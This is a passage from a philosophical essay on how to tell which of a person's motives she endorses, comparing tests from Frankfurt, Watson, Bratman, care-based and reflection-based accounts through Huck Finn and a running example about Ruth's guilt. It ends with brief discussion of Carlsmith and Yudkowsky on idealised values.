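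The test can accommodate the dancer, because she does think that dancing is good, just not best. Frankfurt's own examples are harder to accommodate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* quotes him on a mother who puts her need for a relationship above what is best by a measure she no longer regards as decisive, and who may be glad to do so. It also quotes him as suspecting that he would go on loving his children even if he somehow concluded that it was not desirable to seek their well-being, and as denying that this would show he had become alienated from his love. His love would then go entirely against his judgement, but it would still seem to be his.

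### Huckleberry Finn

The best-known counterexample comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck grew up among people who regard slaves as property, and as they near the place where Jim will be free, he concludes that he is helping to rob Jim's owner, a woman who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two men hunting for runaway slaves stop him and ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't get the words out. He says the man is white, then reproaches himself for lacking "the spunk of a rabbit".

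Huck judges that he ought to turn Jim in, but a motive contrary to that judgement stops him. Watson's test therefore seems to class the best thing about Huck as an unendorsed motive, like the squash player's urge.

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) introduced the case to philosophers as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. By "sympathy" Bennett meant any fellow-feeling, which may lead someone to a moral judgement but is not itself one. He noticed that all the reasons are on the side of Huck's conscience, and that Huck has no opposing argument but just feels sick when Jim calls him his best friend. Bennett did not think that sympathy should always win, since a mother who gave in to her feelings might refuse to let the doctor near her sick, frightened child. But he thought people should check their principles against their sympathies, and that Huck was mistaken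 to suppose that the morality he had learned was the only one available. Unable to imagine revising it, Huck decides to give up on morality altogether.

This reading fits Watson's scheme well, since a sympathy without reasons is the kind of blind motive he described. It also makes the test seem oddly dependent on intellectual skill. A boy with the same feelings who was better at abstract argument would have revised his principles, and his sympathy would then have counted as endorsed.

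Arpaly's "Moral Worth" (2002) gives a reading that is harder for Watson to accommodate. She agreed that Huck would deserve no credit if some primitive mechanism had moved him, like the human weakness for animals with big eyes. But on her reading, as Huck talks with Jim on the raft, he keeps noticing things that together give him the impression that Jim is a person just like himself. At one point he even apologises to Jim, to his own surprise. He never reflects on any of this, and no part of him believes that helping Jim is right. He nonetheless hesitates largely because Jim is a person, which is the reason that makes helping him right. Philosophers call acting against one's own best judgement *akrasia*, and Arpaly calls it *inverse akrasia* when, as in Huck's case, the person does the right thing by acting that way.

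Arpaly also mentions a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, then loses sleep helping his classmates. If she is right about such people, a motive can respond to good reasons without coming from a judgement. Such a motive does not obviously fit either side of Watson's contrast between judgement and blind desire.

### Replies open to a defender of Watson

A defender of Watson could start by separating praise from endorsement. Huck could deserve credit for his reluctance even if he did not endorse it. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes views on which a person's real self consists of what she truly cares about, even if she has not endorsed it or does not know of it. The defender can reply that these views are no longer about endorsement. *Praise, blame and the whole self* (Arpaly and Schroeder, 1999) likewise draws a conclusion about praise rather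 than endorsement, and ties praise to how well a motive is integrated with the whole personality.

*Demystifying the Deep Self View* makes a similar distinction in discussing another of Arpaly's cases, in which Lynn discovers that she is a lesbian and wishes she were not. A theory can hold that Lynn's desires lack the authority to speak for her when we ask what she is responsible for, and still allow that they are an authentic part of who she is. This seems right, and it protects Watson's account of free action. But it splits the original question in two, because someone deciding what Lynn's copy should keep would have to choose between authority, which would exclude these desires, and authenticity, which would include them.

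Another reply is that Huck's conscience resembles the aversion to divorce, a leftover of his upbringing expressed in moral language. Twain described the episode as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". But the person with the aversion sees no justification for it, whereas Huck thinks the better arguments favor his conscience and can't answer them. Asking what he would say in a cool moment doesn't help either, because he has such a moment just after he resolves to turn Jim in, when he feels "light as a feather".

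Holton gives the defender more support in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, arguing that Huck has no settled judgement to act against when he lies. When Twain read the episode aloud on tour about ten years after writing the book, he added a line in which Huck can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. In another addition, Huck complains that his conscience would have kept him awake whichever way he had acted. On this reading, conscience indiscriminately applies any code a person has absorbed, and Huck already half recognises that his loyalty to Jim is moral too.

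Arpaly replies, in a passage Holton quotes, that her argument never depended on reading Twain correctly. It requires only that a boy like her Huck could exist. The same reply would also work against Clarke (2020), who thinks, in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, that a careful reading of the whole novel, especially its final part, supports neither her lesson nor Bennett's. Holton accepts that such a boy could exist, but thinks such people are rare, because most of us like to think well of ourselves and so have an incentive to notice our own good motives. He also thinks that sympathy pushes us towards moral belief much as sight pushes us towards belief about what is in front of us. We can resist the push, but it remains, just as the lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after we have measured them.

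If Holton is right, Huck is no longer a clear case of a good motive opposing a person's judgement. But the test then can't classify Huck's motive at the moment that matters most, because he has no judgement at that point. And if feelings routinely push people into judgements, the two sources of motivation are less independent than Watson needed them to be.

None of these replies deals easily with a later episode, in which Huck faces the same choice again and declares, "All right, then, I'll GO to hell". According to Oxford University Press's account, he clearly thinks he is doing the wrong thing. Yet this time he makes a decision, and he seems to stand behind it as completely as anyone could. Holton would read this crisis like the first one, as a conflict between two moralities. Taken at face value, though, it is a case of what Watson conceded in 1987. But if standing behind a motive is different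 from judging its object good, Watson needs to explain what it is, as Frankfurt was trying to do.

### Ruth's motives again

Ruth craves cigarettes and judges that she should not smoke, but she could still be more like the man who blames the devil or more like the celibate. If she thinks she would lose nothing by never wanting another cigarette, the craving is unendorsed. But if she thinks that the cigarette after dinner was one of the pleasures of her day and that her lungs matter more, she places some value on what she craves and objects only to wanting it so much.

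Her love for her son counts as endorsed because she judges his welfare good. This improves on Frankfurt's 1971 test because she need not have formed any desire about her own love. But the result depends on her judgement, and it is hard to believe that the love would stop being hers if a clever person argued her out of that judgement.

The wish for admiration is a matter of degree. Ruth thinks the respect of people who know her work is worth having, but she wants it much more than she thinks it is worth.

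Watson remarked that most emotions, unlike lust, involve beliefs and some sort of valuation, and suggested that this may be why Plato gave the soul a third part. When a colleague takes credit for her work, Ruth's anger includes the judgement that he has wronged her, and she would still say so the next morning. When she gets angry at a slow waiter, she would later take back what she thought of him. The test therefore works well for particular episodes of anger, but less well for the quick temper that produces them, which has no object of its own for her to judge good or bad.

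Watson's test gives a much firmer answer than Frankfurt's about Ruth's guilt over missing church. She no longer believes and sees no reason to go, but she feels guilty anyway, which is almost exactly like the aversion to divorce. The guilt is therefore unendorsed on Watson's test, even if she stopped struggling with it years ago, in which case Frankfurt's 1992 version would count it as hers. Arpaly's reading of Huck is a reason for some caution. The guilt may be only habit, or it may be a response to something Ruth cares about but has never put into words, such as the people she used to sit with every Sunday.

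## Sorting motives by long-term policies and cares

Frankfurt's test and Watson's both classify Ruth's motives by her attitudes at a particular time. Frankfurt's depends on whether she wants her guilt to move her on a given Sunday, and Watson's on whether she judges churchgoing worthwhile that day. Other philosophers think a single desire or judgement isn't enough to show what a person endorses, so they look at how a motive fits into her life over months and years.

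### Policies about what counts as a reason

In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that a theory of human action has to allow for the fact that adults reflect on their motives, form plans and policies, and see themselves as lasting through time. A policy is a general plan for a certain kind of situation, such as always wearing a seat belt. Bratman calls policies about deliberation itself *self-governing policies*. For example, Ruth might have a policy of giving her craving no weight when she decides how to spend a break, and of giving her son's school play a lot of weight when she decides whether to work late.

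By Bratman's test, a desire is Ruth's own if she has a self-governing policy of treating it as a reason when she deliberates and is satisfied with that policy, which roughly means that none of her other policies undermines it. The craving fails the test however strong it is, because her policy is to ignore it. Bratman also allows for *quasi-policies*, such as an ideal of good citizenship. Someone with this ideal gives more weight to desires that promote it and less to desires that violate it, without having formed an intention to do so.

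Policies matter so much to Bratman because they connect different times in a person's life. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) describes someone who expects to be short of time at an interview that evening and decides beforehand how to answer certain questions. Earlier in the day, he intends to answer that way through an intention he expects still to have in the evening. In the evening, he intends to answer that way as a way of carrying out his earlier decision. Each intention refers to the other, and the evening's detailed plans fill in the partial ones he made before. Bratman compares this to two people doing something together. A policy can connect someone's decisions in the same way over decades.

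This is also how he hopes to stop the regress that troubled Frankfurt. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. According to a tradition that goes back to John Locke, a person at one time is the same person as someone at a later time because of psychological connections between them.
2. Plans and policies create and maintain many of these connections.
3. So when a policy controls Ruth's craving, the craving is under the control of something that helps to make her one person over time.
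4. Control by a state with that role is a good candidate for control by Ruth herself, and the policy doesn't need a further attitude to approve of it.

Watson had objected that second-order desires were just more competing desires. Bratman can reply that a policy has a function that ordinary desires of any order lack.

The account also differs from Watson's because a policy can settle what a judgement leaves open. Bratman discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man thinks the two values can't be compared, so his judgement favours neither choice. If he decides to stay and later switches, he acts on something he values both times, but Bratman thinks he governs himself less over time than if he had kept to his decision. Two people with the same judgements could therefore endorse different things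 because they had settled on different policies.

### Being estranged from one's own policy

A review of Bratman's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that people can form intentions out of weakness of will and feel alienated from what they then do. This is why Bratman relies on self-governing policies rather than intentions in general. But people can also become alienated from their policies. Suppose Ruth, after a humiliating appraisal in her twenties, resolved to weigh every decision at work by how it would look to her manager. Fifteen years later she still does this, and winces whenever she notices. The policy has organised more of her life than most of her opinions have, so by Bratman's reasoning it should have a strong claim to represent where she stands.

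Bratman could say that she isn't satisfied with the policy. Whether that works depends on what satisfaction requires. If only a conflicting policy can make her dissatisfied with a policy, wincing doesn't count, and she is satisfied with a policy she feels alienated from. If any restlessness is enough, the requirement is too strict. Christopher Franklin, a critic of Bratman's theory, points out that people can determine their own actions while still dissatisfied. He imagines Kevin, who cares about both philosophy and his family and is torn over how to spend his summer. After a moment of awakening, Kevin judges it best to devote the summer to his family and decides to do so. The decision seems fully his, although he had no settled policy in favour of it beforehand.

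Franklin also attacks the argument from identity over time. An unwilling addict's craving may connect different times in his life much as a policy does, yet he is still alienated from it. If so, such connections can't be enough to make a motive part of a person's own standpoint. Bratman could reply that policies connect those times better or more centrally than cravings do. That seems true of most people, but it may not be true of someone whose whole week revolves around getting the drug.

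Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, raise a different problem by asking whether someone can have a policy of treating a desire as a reason while believing that it isn't one. If she can, it is hard to see why the policy would make the desire her own. Ruth, for example, might have kept a rule against eating after eight o'clock long after she stopped believing that it did any good. If she can't, having the policy seems to amount to judging that the desire gives her a reason, and Bratman's test becomes close to Watson's. People do keep rules they no longer believe in, so the first possibility looks more troublesome for Bratman.

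The test cannot classify a motive when the person has no policy or ideal that bears on it. Most people presumably have no policy about enjoying gossip or liking the smell of rain. Very young children have hardly any policies about deliberation, and it would be odd to conclude that none of their motives is really theirs.

### Caring and love

In his later work, Frankfurt put less emphasis on second-order desires and more on what people care about and love. *Wholehearted Love* (Jech, 2009) quotes his remark that caring may be "nothing more than a certain complex mode of wanting" something. Caring is more complex than merely wanting because it involves a commitment over time. Someone who merely wants an ice cream won't mind if the desire goes away, but a person who cares about her garden is committed to continuing to care about it, and this commitment gives many of her separate desires their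 purpose.

Frankfurt thought that caring about something needn't rest on any assessment of it. The caring has causes, but he held that it may be a brute fact about a person that something is important to her. Sometimes she finds that she can't bring herself to act against what she cares about, which he called *volitional necessity*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded this experience as the best indication of where a person stands. On this view, a father who can't bring himself to abandon his children has learned something about himself that he couldn't have learned by listing his opinions.

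An addict may be equally unable to act otherwise, so inability can't be the whole test. Frankfurt separated the two cases by saying that the father doesn't want to overcome his inability, while the unwilling addict does. This is plausible, but it again depends on a person's attitude towards their own motives, and we can again ask why that attitude has authority.

Jech thinks that making caring fundamental causes a deeper problem. Frankfurt held that neither reason nor human nature determines what a person ought to care about, and that her reasons start from her cares. But if nothing else determines which of two conflicting cares deserves her loyalty, then disowning one just means siding with the other. Jech concludes that in Frankfurt's system disowning a desire is "little more than an exercise in self-deception". That seems too strong, since a person can side with one care and still admit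 to having the other. But Jech's argument does suggest that the care she sides against remains hers.

### Caring without reflection

Agnieszka Jaworska argued in *Caring and Internality* (2007) that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care about things. If they can, then caring doesn't require the ability to reflect on one's own motives. She thinks *internality*, the property of a motive that belongs to a person's own point of view, doesn't require this ability either.

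Caring, in her account, is a structure of many emotions that share an object. A brief whim lacks this structure. A small boy who cares about his mother is happy when she is cheerful, frightened when she is ill, and eager to comfort her when she cries. He has no second-order volitions, no considered view of the good life, and no policy about which desires to treat as reasons. Likewise, a woman with Alzheimer's disease may no longer be able to plan a meal but still be delighted to help cook for her family, anxious that everyone should have enough, and hurt when somebody takes the knife away from her. It would be strange to call either person's concerns alien forces, like the unwilling addict's craving.

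Applying this test means looking for the web of emotions to which each of a person's motives belongs. The person doesn't need to reflect on their motives, so the test can handle many cases that the others can't. Its implications for cravings are much less clear. A smoker may be anxious when the packet is nearly empty, relieved when the shop turns out to be open, and annoyed when a train is delayed between cigarette breaks. These emotions also cluster around an object. Perhaps the difference is that the smoker is worried about being without cigarettes, whereas the boy is worried about his mother herself. But people with a serious interest in wine or tobacco can care about more than relief, and some of them are addicted too.

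Jaworska shares Bratman's idea that internal motives help to hold a life together, and argues that emotions about the same object are connected through that object. Franklin objects that a shared object doesn't connect two attitudes. He believes that the Lakers will win the championship and also wants them to win, but neither attitude refers to the other. The emotions involved in caring do seem more closely connected, because relief that a child is safe makes little sense without an earlier fear for him. But these emotions are connected by what they are about and how they follow one another, not by the kind of cross-reference that Bratman found in plans.

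According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska considers caring enough for being a self capable of governing itself, but not enough for expressing autonomy in particular choices. For example, a woman who cares about both her mother and her job abroad may know that both cares are internal and still not know whether to move home.

### A self made of conflicting cares

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, accepts this kind of conflict as normal. In his account of moral responsibility, people are responsible for actions that express their *deep self*, the part of the mind made up of their cares. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* explains that Sripada identifies a care by four dispositions. A person who cares about something wants it for its own sake, is committed to continuing to want it, tends to judge it good, and has emotions that rise and fall with how it fares.

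To see the second disposition, imagine a pill that would painlessly remove one of Ruth's motives. If she would be indifferent to taking it, the motive isn't a care, because part of her would feel the loss of anything she cares about, even if she took the pill for good reasons. Ruth would probably take a pill for her craving quickly, though perhaps with a moment's regret about the cigarette after dinner, but she would be horrified by a pill that removed her love for her son.

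Sripada holds that a person can be wrong about her own cares, because a state counts as a care by how it functions, not by what she thinks of it. He also describes the deep self as a mosaic, in which cares may conflict and some may be bad. In one of his examples, a woman loves her husband but is vain enough to seek the attention of other men. Her flirting with a colleague expresses her vanity, which is a small part of her deep self, so the flirting expresses her deep self too, even though most of her cares oppose it.

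This is a sensible view of responsibility, but it draws a different boundary from the one between endorsed and unendorsed motives. If the woman sincerely wished to be rid of her vanity, Sripada would still place it inside her deep self, but Frankfurt's 1971 test would class it as unendorsed. We therefore can't tell whether she endorses a motive just from knowing that it is one of her cares.

Sripada draws a line around cares and thinks there is always a fact about whether a given state is one. It is less obvious that the line is sharp, since all four dispositions vary in strength and a person can have some without the others. Ruth wants admiration for its own sake, and her mood depends heavily on it. But she thinks it matters less than her desire for it would suggest, and she would be ambivalent about the pill. Her wish has most of what makes something a care, but it isn't clear how much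 is enough.

How much a person cares about something matters even more when cares conflict. Sripada argues that an unwilling addict's drug use does not express his deep self, even though the drug gives him pleasure and most people care about pleasure. The addict ranks his health and relationships far above this kind of pleasure, and that ranking, rather than the line between what he cares about and what he doesn't, keeps the action from counting as his own. The gap between ranked cares can be large or small, and McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, doubts that ranking gives the right results for real people. He argues that Sripada's account would hold people who are struggling to recover responsible for their relapses, which he finds counterintuitive. Unlike Frankfurt's addict, who hates his addiction completely, someone in recovery may well still care about something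 the drug gives her.

*Inverse enkrasia and the real self* identifies a gap in accounts based on cares. Arpaly's student, who preaches selfishness but cares about other people, might one day act on her principles and refuse to help a charity. The refusal goes against everything she cares about, but she chose it deliberately and seems blameworthy for it. If so, her considered judgement has some authority even when none of her cares supports it.

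### Fit and stability

Arpaly and Schroeder's Whole Self theory, unlike theories of a "real self", privileges no part of the mind. It considers all of a person's beliefs and desires. A motive is better integrated the deeper it is and the less it conflicts with the person's other deep beliefs and desires. An action is more fully the person's own when the motives behind it are better integrated, whether they come from reason or appetite. Ruth's love for her son is deep and agrees with almost everything else about her, so it is very well integrated. Her craving may be deep as well, but it conflicts with her wish to stay healthy and her decision to quit.

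Since integration comes in degrees, the theory doesn't need a cut-off. It would be strange if one more conflicting belief could turn a motive from Ruth's own into an alien one. The theory instead gives something like a profile of her motives, with her love near the top and her craving much lower down.

The profile is also indeterminate, because depth and lack of conflict don't always go together. Ruth's liking for window seats is shallow but unopposed, while her temper is deep and much in her opposes it. Saying which is better integrated would require a way to weigh depth against harmony, and her psychology doesn't seem to provide one.

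A motive can also score low on integration without being faulty. *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict* (Brunning, 2015) criticises the ideal of a mind free of conflict and ambivalence. The woman nursing her demanding father might endorse both her love and her resentment, even though each lowers the other's integration.

Sayre-McCord and Smith propose a different kind of scale, on which a belief or desire is a person's own to the extent that it is *robust*, or hard to change. A mother might be equally confident that her son is a responsible supermarket employee and that the Sydney Swans are the strongest team in Australian Rules football. A few bad results would change her mind about the Swans, so they call that belief *fragile*. Her belief about her son is robust because hardly anything would change it. It may be robust because she has excellent evidence or because she refuses to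 consider any evidence.

They intend this as an account of what a person is like, which may differ from what she approves of. They argue that an alcoholic can sincerely want her desire to drink not to move her, yet the desire may still be so central to her that she could not honestly disown it. They suggest that Frankfurt's test might capture what a person *willingly* owns, and that their own captures what others could accurately identify her with. The distinction is useful because a motive can be very robust even when the person wishes it gone. By their test, a stubborn craving would count as more fully Ruth's own than a resolution she made last week to give up smoking.

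### What the tests imply about Ruth's guilt

These accounts classify Ruth's love for her son the same way. It is a care on every definition, it is stable and well integrated, and even Bratman's account can include it if being a good mother is one of her ideals. They differ on her guilt over missing church, even when we fill in the details.

Suppose Ruth never lets the guilt affect her plans for Sunday, and calls it irrational when a friend asks. She has felt it for twenty years, and no argument has weakened it. She is also pleased whenever she hears from the people she used to sit with at church, and she was upset to learn that it might close.

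By Bratman's test, Ruth's guilt is not her own, because her policy is to give it no weight. Jaworska's account would count it as her own if it is part of the same web of emotions as her pleasure at the letters and her distress about the closure, because she would then care about the congregation and feel guilty about deserting it. Sripada could say much the same, since he suggests that a man with puritanical reactions to sex might really care about pleasing his family and church.

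Ruth's guilt may have a less flattering explanation. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* adapts the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between accepting a norm and being in its grip. Someone who has kept kosher since childhood may realise that the rules mean nothing to her and that she has only been going through the motions. If Ruth's guilt is like that, it could be unrelated to her affection for the congregation, even though she feels both, and the care-based tests would place it outside the boundary of her endorsed values. Whether her guilt is like that is at least partly a factual question. One could find out, for instance, whether it fades after she spends an afternoon with her old friends.

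If it does fade, the guilt comes from a real care, but the tests still give different results. Bratman's policy test excludes the guilt, while the care-based tests include it. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory would probably place it in the middle, because it is deep and fits her affections but conflicts with her beliefs. The guilt would be very much her own by Sayre-McCord and Smith's measure, even if it were pure habit.

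This violates the agreement requirement, and ignorance about Ruth can't explain it, because all the tests use the same facts. Each test also gets most of the easy cases right and relies on her own attitudes.

One could try to restore agreement by saying that only some of these tests are about endorsement. Sayre-McCord and Smith say theirs isn't about what a person willingly owns, and Sripada is interested in responsibility. If we set aside the accounts based on cares, fit and stability, Bratman's test agrees with Watson's about the guilt. It also agrees with Frankfurt's 1971 test if Ruth simply wants the guilt not to move her, though Frankfurt's 1992 version may still disagree.

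But the small boy who comforts his mother has no policies or considered judgements, so without caring as a test, his love for her would not count as endorsed. Anyone who finds that absurd has to let caring count in his case, and then needs a reason not to count it in Ruth's. A defender could say that reflection replaces caring as the test once a person is able to reflect. Ruth's rejection of her guilt would then outrank the care behind that guilt, provided that reflection gives her a settled answer.

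## Whether reflection settles what a person endorses

Ruth tells friends that her guilt about missing church is irrational, but she has never thought about it carefully. Many philosophers would give less weight to what she says now than to what she would conclude after *idealised reflection*, meaning reflection with full information, clear thinking and enough time. On this proposal, Ruth endorses a motive if she would still support it after such reflection.

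This might settle the disagreements between the earlier tests, since Ruth could weigh her policies, judgements and cares against each other before answering. It also gives a plausible answer for the depressed drinker, who met Frankfurt's 1992 definition of satisfaction because he had lost interest in fighting his drinking. If his depression lifted and he thought about the last few years, he would probably want to fight the drinking again.

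### Practical identities

Christine Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, argued that reflection has authority because people need reasons to act. Thomas Nagel, in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, quotes her remark that our ability to attend to our own mental activities is also an ability "to distance ourselves from them, and to call them into question". Once Ruth notices that she wants to snap at a waiter, wanting to is no longer enough, and she has to decide whether the desire gives her a reason. If she decides it does, she has given the desire what Korsgaard calls *reflective endorsement*.

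Ruth decides by consulting her *practical identity*, which Korsgaard defines as "a description under which you value yourself" and find your life worth living. Most people have several, and Ruth values herself as a mother, as someone good at her job, and as a loyal friend. The impulse to leave work when her son is ill passes the test easily, because she could hardly ignore it and still value herself as his mother. Her guilt about church seems to fail, because it belongs to an identity she has given up. But it might pass if she thinks of it as loyalty to the people she used to sit with. Korsgaard's theory includes no ranking of Ruth's identities and no rule for choosing between these descriptions of her guilt.

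Frankfurt's critics had asked why an endorsing attitude should have any authority. Korsgaard's answer goes roughly as follows:

1. A being who reflects can't act without reasons.
2. Her reasons come from her practical identities.
3. She could give up any particular identity, such as being a churchgoer.
4. She couldn't give up all of them and still act, because she would have no reasons left.
5. She therefore needs some practical identity simply because she is a reflective being, and when she acts on any of them she treats her own humanity as valuable.

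In a passage that Philosophy News quotes, Korsgaard concludes from this that "human beings are valuable". If the argument works, it stops the regress at something Ruth can't coherently reject. But to decide whether to keep feeling guilty on Sundays, she has to rely on the identities she could give up, because valuing her own humanity doesn't settle that question.

G. A. Cohen objected to Korsgaard that a Mafioso could value himself as a man of strength and honour and so feel bound to do something hideous. *Deep Reflection* defends Korsgaard by arguing that such a man has reflected inadequately. This may help her moral theory, but whether it helps us find out what the Mafioso endorses depends on what "adequately" means. If it means missing no facts and avoiding contradiction, he might reflect adequately and still be a Mafioso. If he doesn't count as having reflected adequately until he gives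 up crime, the test relies on an observer's morals rather than his own attitudes.

### Desiring to desire, under ideal conditions

Other philosophers specify the conditions for reflection and leave the outcome open. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) discusses theories on which values are whatever people would favour under suitable conditions. David Lewis's contribution, reprinted under the same title (Lewis, 1999), defines values as what we would tend to value under ideal conditions.

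Lewis defined valuing something as desiring to desire it. His example is a thoughtful addict who desires his high but wishes he didn't, and who desires to desire an ordinary, sober state of mind. By this definition, the addict values sobriety even though he doesn't yet want it. Lewis's "ideal conditions" are those of "full imaginative acquaintance", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*. Roughly, the person has to imagine vividly and thoroughly what having the thing would be like. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that "we" can refer to a single person if others wouldn't share her dispositions, so Ruth can apply the definition to herself alone.

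Lewis's definition of valuing drops Frankfurt's requirement that the person want to act on the desire. Taken literally, it therefore implies that the doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug values the drug. A defender could reply that the doctor wants the craving only for what it would teach him, and could restrict the definition to desires that a person wants to have for their own sake.

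Lewis's conditions allow Ruth to be wrong about her own values. She may want to be rid of her guilt today, then properly imagine a Sunday without it and find that she would miss the guilt. But the conditions concern only imagination. If a skilful hypnotist has arranged what she desires to desire, vividly imagining the alternatives may not change those desires.

### The ideal adviser

In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton argued that a person's good consists in what a better-informed version of that person would want him to want. He imagined Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

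Lonnie-Plus gives advice rather than just setting an example, and Michael Smith used Watson's angry squash player to explain why that difference matters. A perfectly rational version of the player would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But if the actual player walked over, he might well hit his opponent, so the rational version would advise him to leave the court.

Which motives a person endorses can depend on whether she should copy her ideal self or follow her ideal self's advice. Suppose Ruth rings two lonely members of her old congregation every week and would forget to if she didn't feel guilty. An ideal Ruth would ring them without needing any guilt, so if the actual Ruth should copy her, she should lose the guilt. But the ideal Ruth, knowing how forgetful the actual one is, might advise her to keep it. It is a little odd to call a motive endorsed because an adviser would recommend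 it for its usefulness, though people do endorse some of their motives in this way.

Smith holds that judging something desirable means believing that one would want it in a certain ideal state, a formula he repeats in *Exploring the Implications of the Dispositional Theory of Value* (2009). He accepted Michael Stocker's observation that tired, ill or despairing people may see clearly what is good and feel no desire to pursue it. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* he replied that a perfectly rational person's mind would suffer no such interference, which is why his account handles the depressed drinker so well. Smith also thought that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. If he is right, the boundary looks well defined, because two careful reflections by the same person would be unlikely to produce different results. But he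 needed this convergence for his theory of reasons, and it is a very large assumption to make about actual people.

### Whether one adviser could compare all the lives

To say which life would suit Ruth best, an adviser has to know what each life is like. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel doubted that one mind could do this. Some experiences can't be understood from a description, so the adviser apparently has to live each life, or something close to it. But some lives depend on not knowing about the others. Sobel's example is an Amish person who doesn't know what the wider society offers. An adviser who vividly remembers city life can't learn what that life is like for the person living it.

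The adviser could perhaps live the lives one at a time, forgetting each before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. She would still have to compare the lives from a single standpoint then, and a quiet life that satisfied her while she lived it might seem dull beside the others. Sobel also worried that the adviser might so far exceed Ruth in knowledge and ability that she would regard Ruth's life much as we would regard our own after severe brain damage, and think Ruth would be better off dead.

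Connie Rosati took the objection further in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). What someone can appreciate in a life depends partly on her character. A person who loves solitude and one who hates being alone will notice different things about a year in a lighthouse, and no single personality is equally sensitive to everything. If we give the adviser whatever traits she needs to appreciate each life, she becomes less and less like Ruth, and Ruth may reasonably ask why the adviser's preferences should count as her own.

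One reply is that the adviser doesn't have to rank every life open to Ruth for her to decide about her guilt. It's enough to compare her life with the guilt and her life without it, and she has some experience of both, since the guilt comes and goes. This reply seems fair for many single motives, but it works less well for a motive that shapes what she can notice, such as her love for her son. A version of Ruth who had lived without that love might not be able to tell what was missing.

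Another answer from Lewis was that different goods might require different conditions of imaginative acquaintance, and that nobody may be able to imagine several of them properly at once. Ruth could then imagine a life of belonging to a congregation on one occasion and a life of independence on another, and discover that both are values for her, but she would have no occasion on which to compare them. Lewis could accept this more easily than most, because he thought that values are many and sometimes incommensurable, and, as Nolan points out, he declined in his 1989 paper to explain how to balance them. On his view, reflection can place both belonging and independence inside the boundary of Ruth's endorsed values without settling which should take priority when they conflict.

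### Which idealisation to use

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that all these views face a prior problem, because "reflection" covers many possible procedures and somebody has to choose one. If an imaginary robot's goal of making paperclips is written in its program, we can make the robot cleverer and then check that the goal hasn't changed. People have no such written goal. Their values are supposed to be whatever the procedure produces, so nobody can check the procedure by asking whether it preserved their values.

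Full information removes plain mistakes like Lonnie's, so it seems like a neutral choice. But most of Ruth's conflicts don't come from such mistakes. She knows what cigarettes do and what her congregation is like. If she can't tell from the facts she already has which of two opposed desires to side with, more facts may not help. Going further means adding traits such as empathy or calm, and Carlsmith asked why calm should be better than excitement if there is no independent truth about values that calm people are better at detecting.

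Ruth could choose the procedure herself, by her present standards. But she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about church, and she could also make mistakes in choosing. Someone might sincerely favour a procedure that ends inquiry early and leaves him permanently deceived. We might object that he wouldn't choose it if he thought more clearly, but that appeals to the choice an idealised person would make. The appeal is circular, because we can't say who the idealised person is until we have chosen a procedure.

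Requiring that people approve of the procedure after going through it doesn't help much. Carlsmith imagined a novel, free of false statements and logical errors, that reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to him might call it brainwashing, but after reading it he would be glad he had and would describe the experience as an insight. Each judgement is stable from the perspective he has when he makes it.

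The best reply, which Carlsmith discusses, is that many different procedures may still agree about a lot. It is hard to think of a plausible way for Ruth to reflect that would lead her to disown her love for her son or welcome nicotine addiction for its own sake. The boundary could be clear for those motives and indeterminate for others. Carlsmith also thought that a person can reject what her idealised self would say, since the fact that she would become a certain kind of person is one more fact for her to respond to. This fits how people treat advice. But if Ruth's response helps determine whether the guilt is hers, part of what reflection was supposed to discover doesn't exist until she has decided.

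In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, proposed that a powerful AI should be guided by what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He allowed that the answer might be unclear. Most of the document concerns humanity as a whole, but it starts with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond and points to the wrong one of two boxes. Giving him the box he asked for would follow his decision but frustrate what Yudkowsky called his *volition*.

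Yudkowsky used three terms for cases harder than Fred's. *Spread* means that the extrapolation might end in any of several quite different places. *Muddle* means that the extrapolated person is still at odds with herself. *Distance* is how far the answer lies from anything the present person could understand or recognise as hers. The woman who loves and resents her demanding father might still be muddled after years of thought. Rosati's stranger is a problem of distance. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act only where spread and muddle were low, which is sensible for a very powerful machine. This restriction also means that his proposal was never meant to sort every motive.

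### Ruth's guilt in two orders

Spread can arise without chance or bad reasoning, just from the order in which a person thinks about things. Suppose that Ruth starts with no leaning either way about whether to stand behind her guilt, and that three considerations bear on it:

- The teacher: her Sunday-school teacher used stories about hell to keep children coming. This counts 2 points against the guilt.
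- The meals: the congregation cooked for her for a month when her son was in hospital. This counts 2 points in favour.
- The calls: the guilt is what reminds her to ring the two lonely members. This counts 1 point in favour.

Ruth interprets each new consideration in light of what she has already accepted. If she leans one way, she gives half weight to any consideration on the other side. She endorses the guilt if the total is positive and disowns it if the total is negative.

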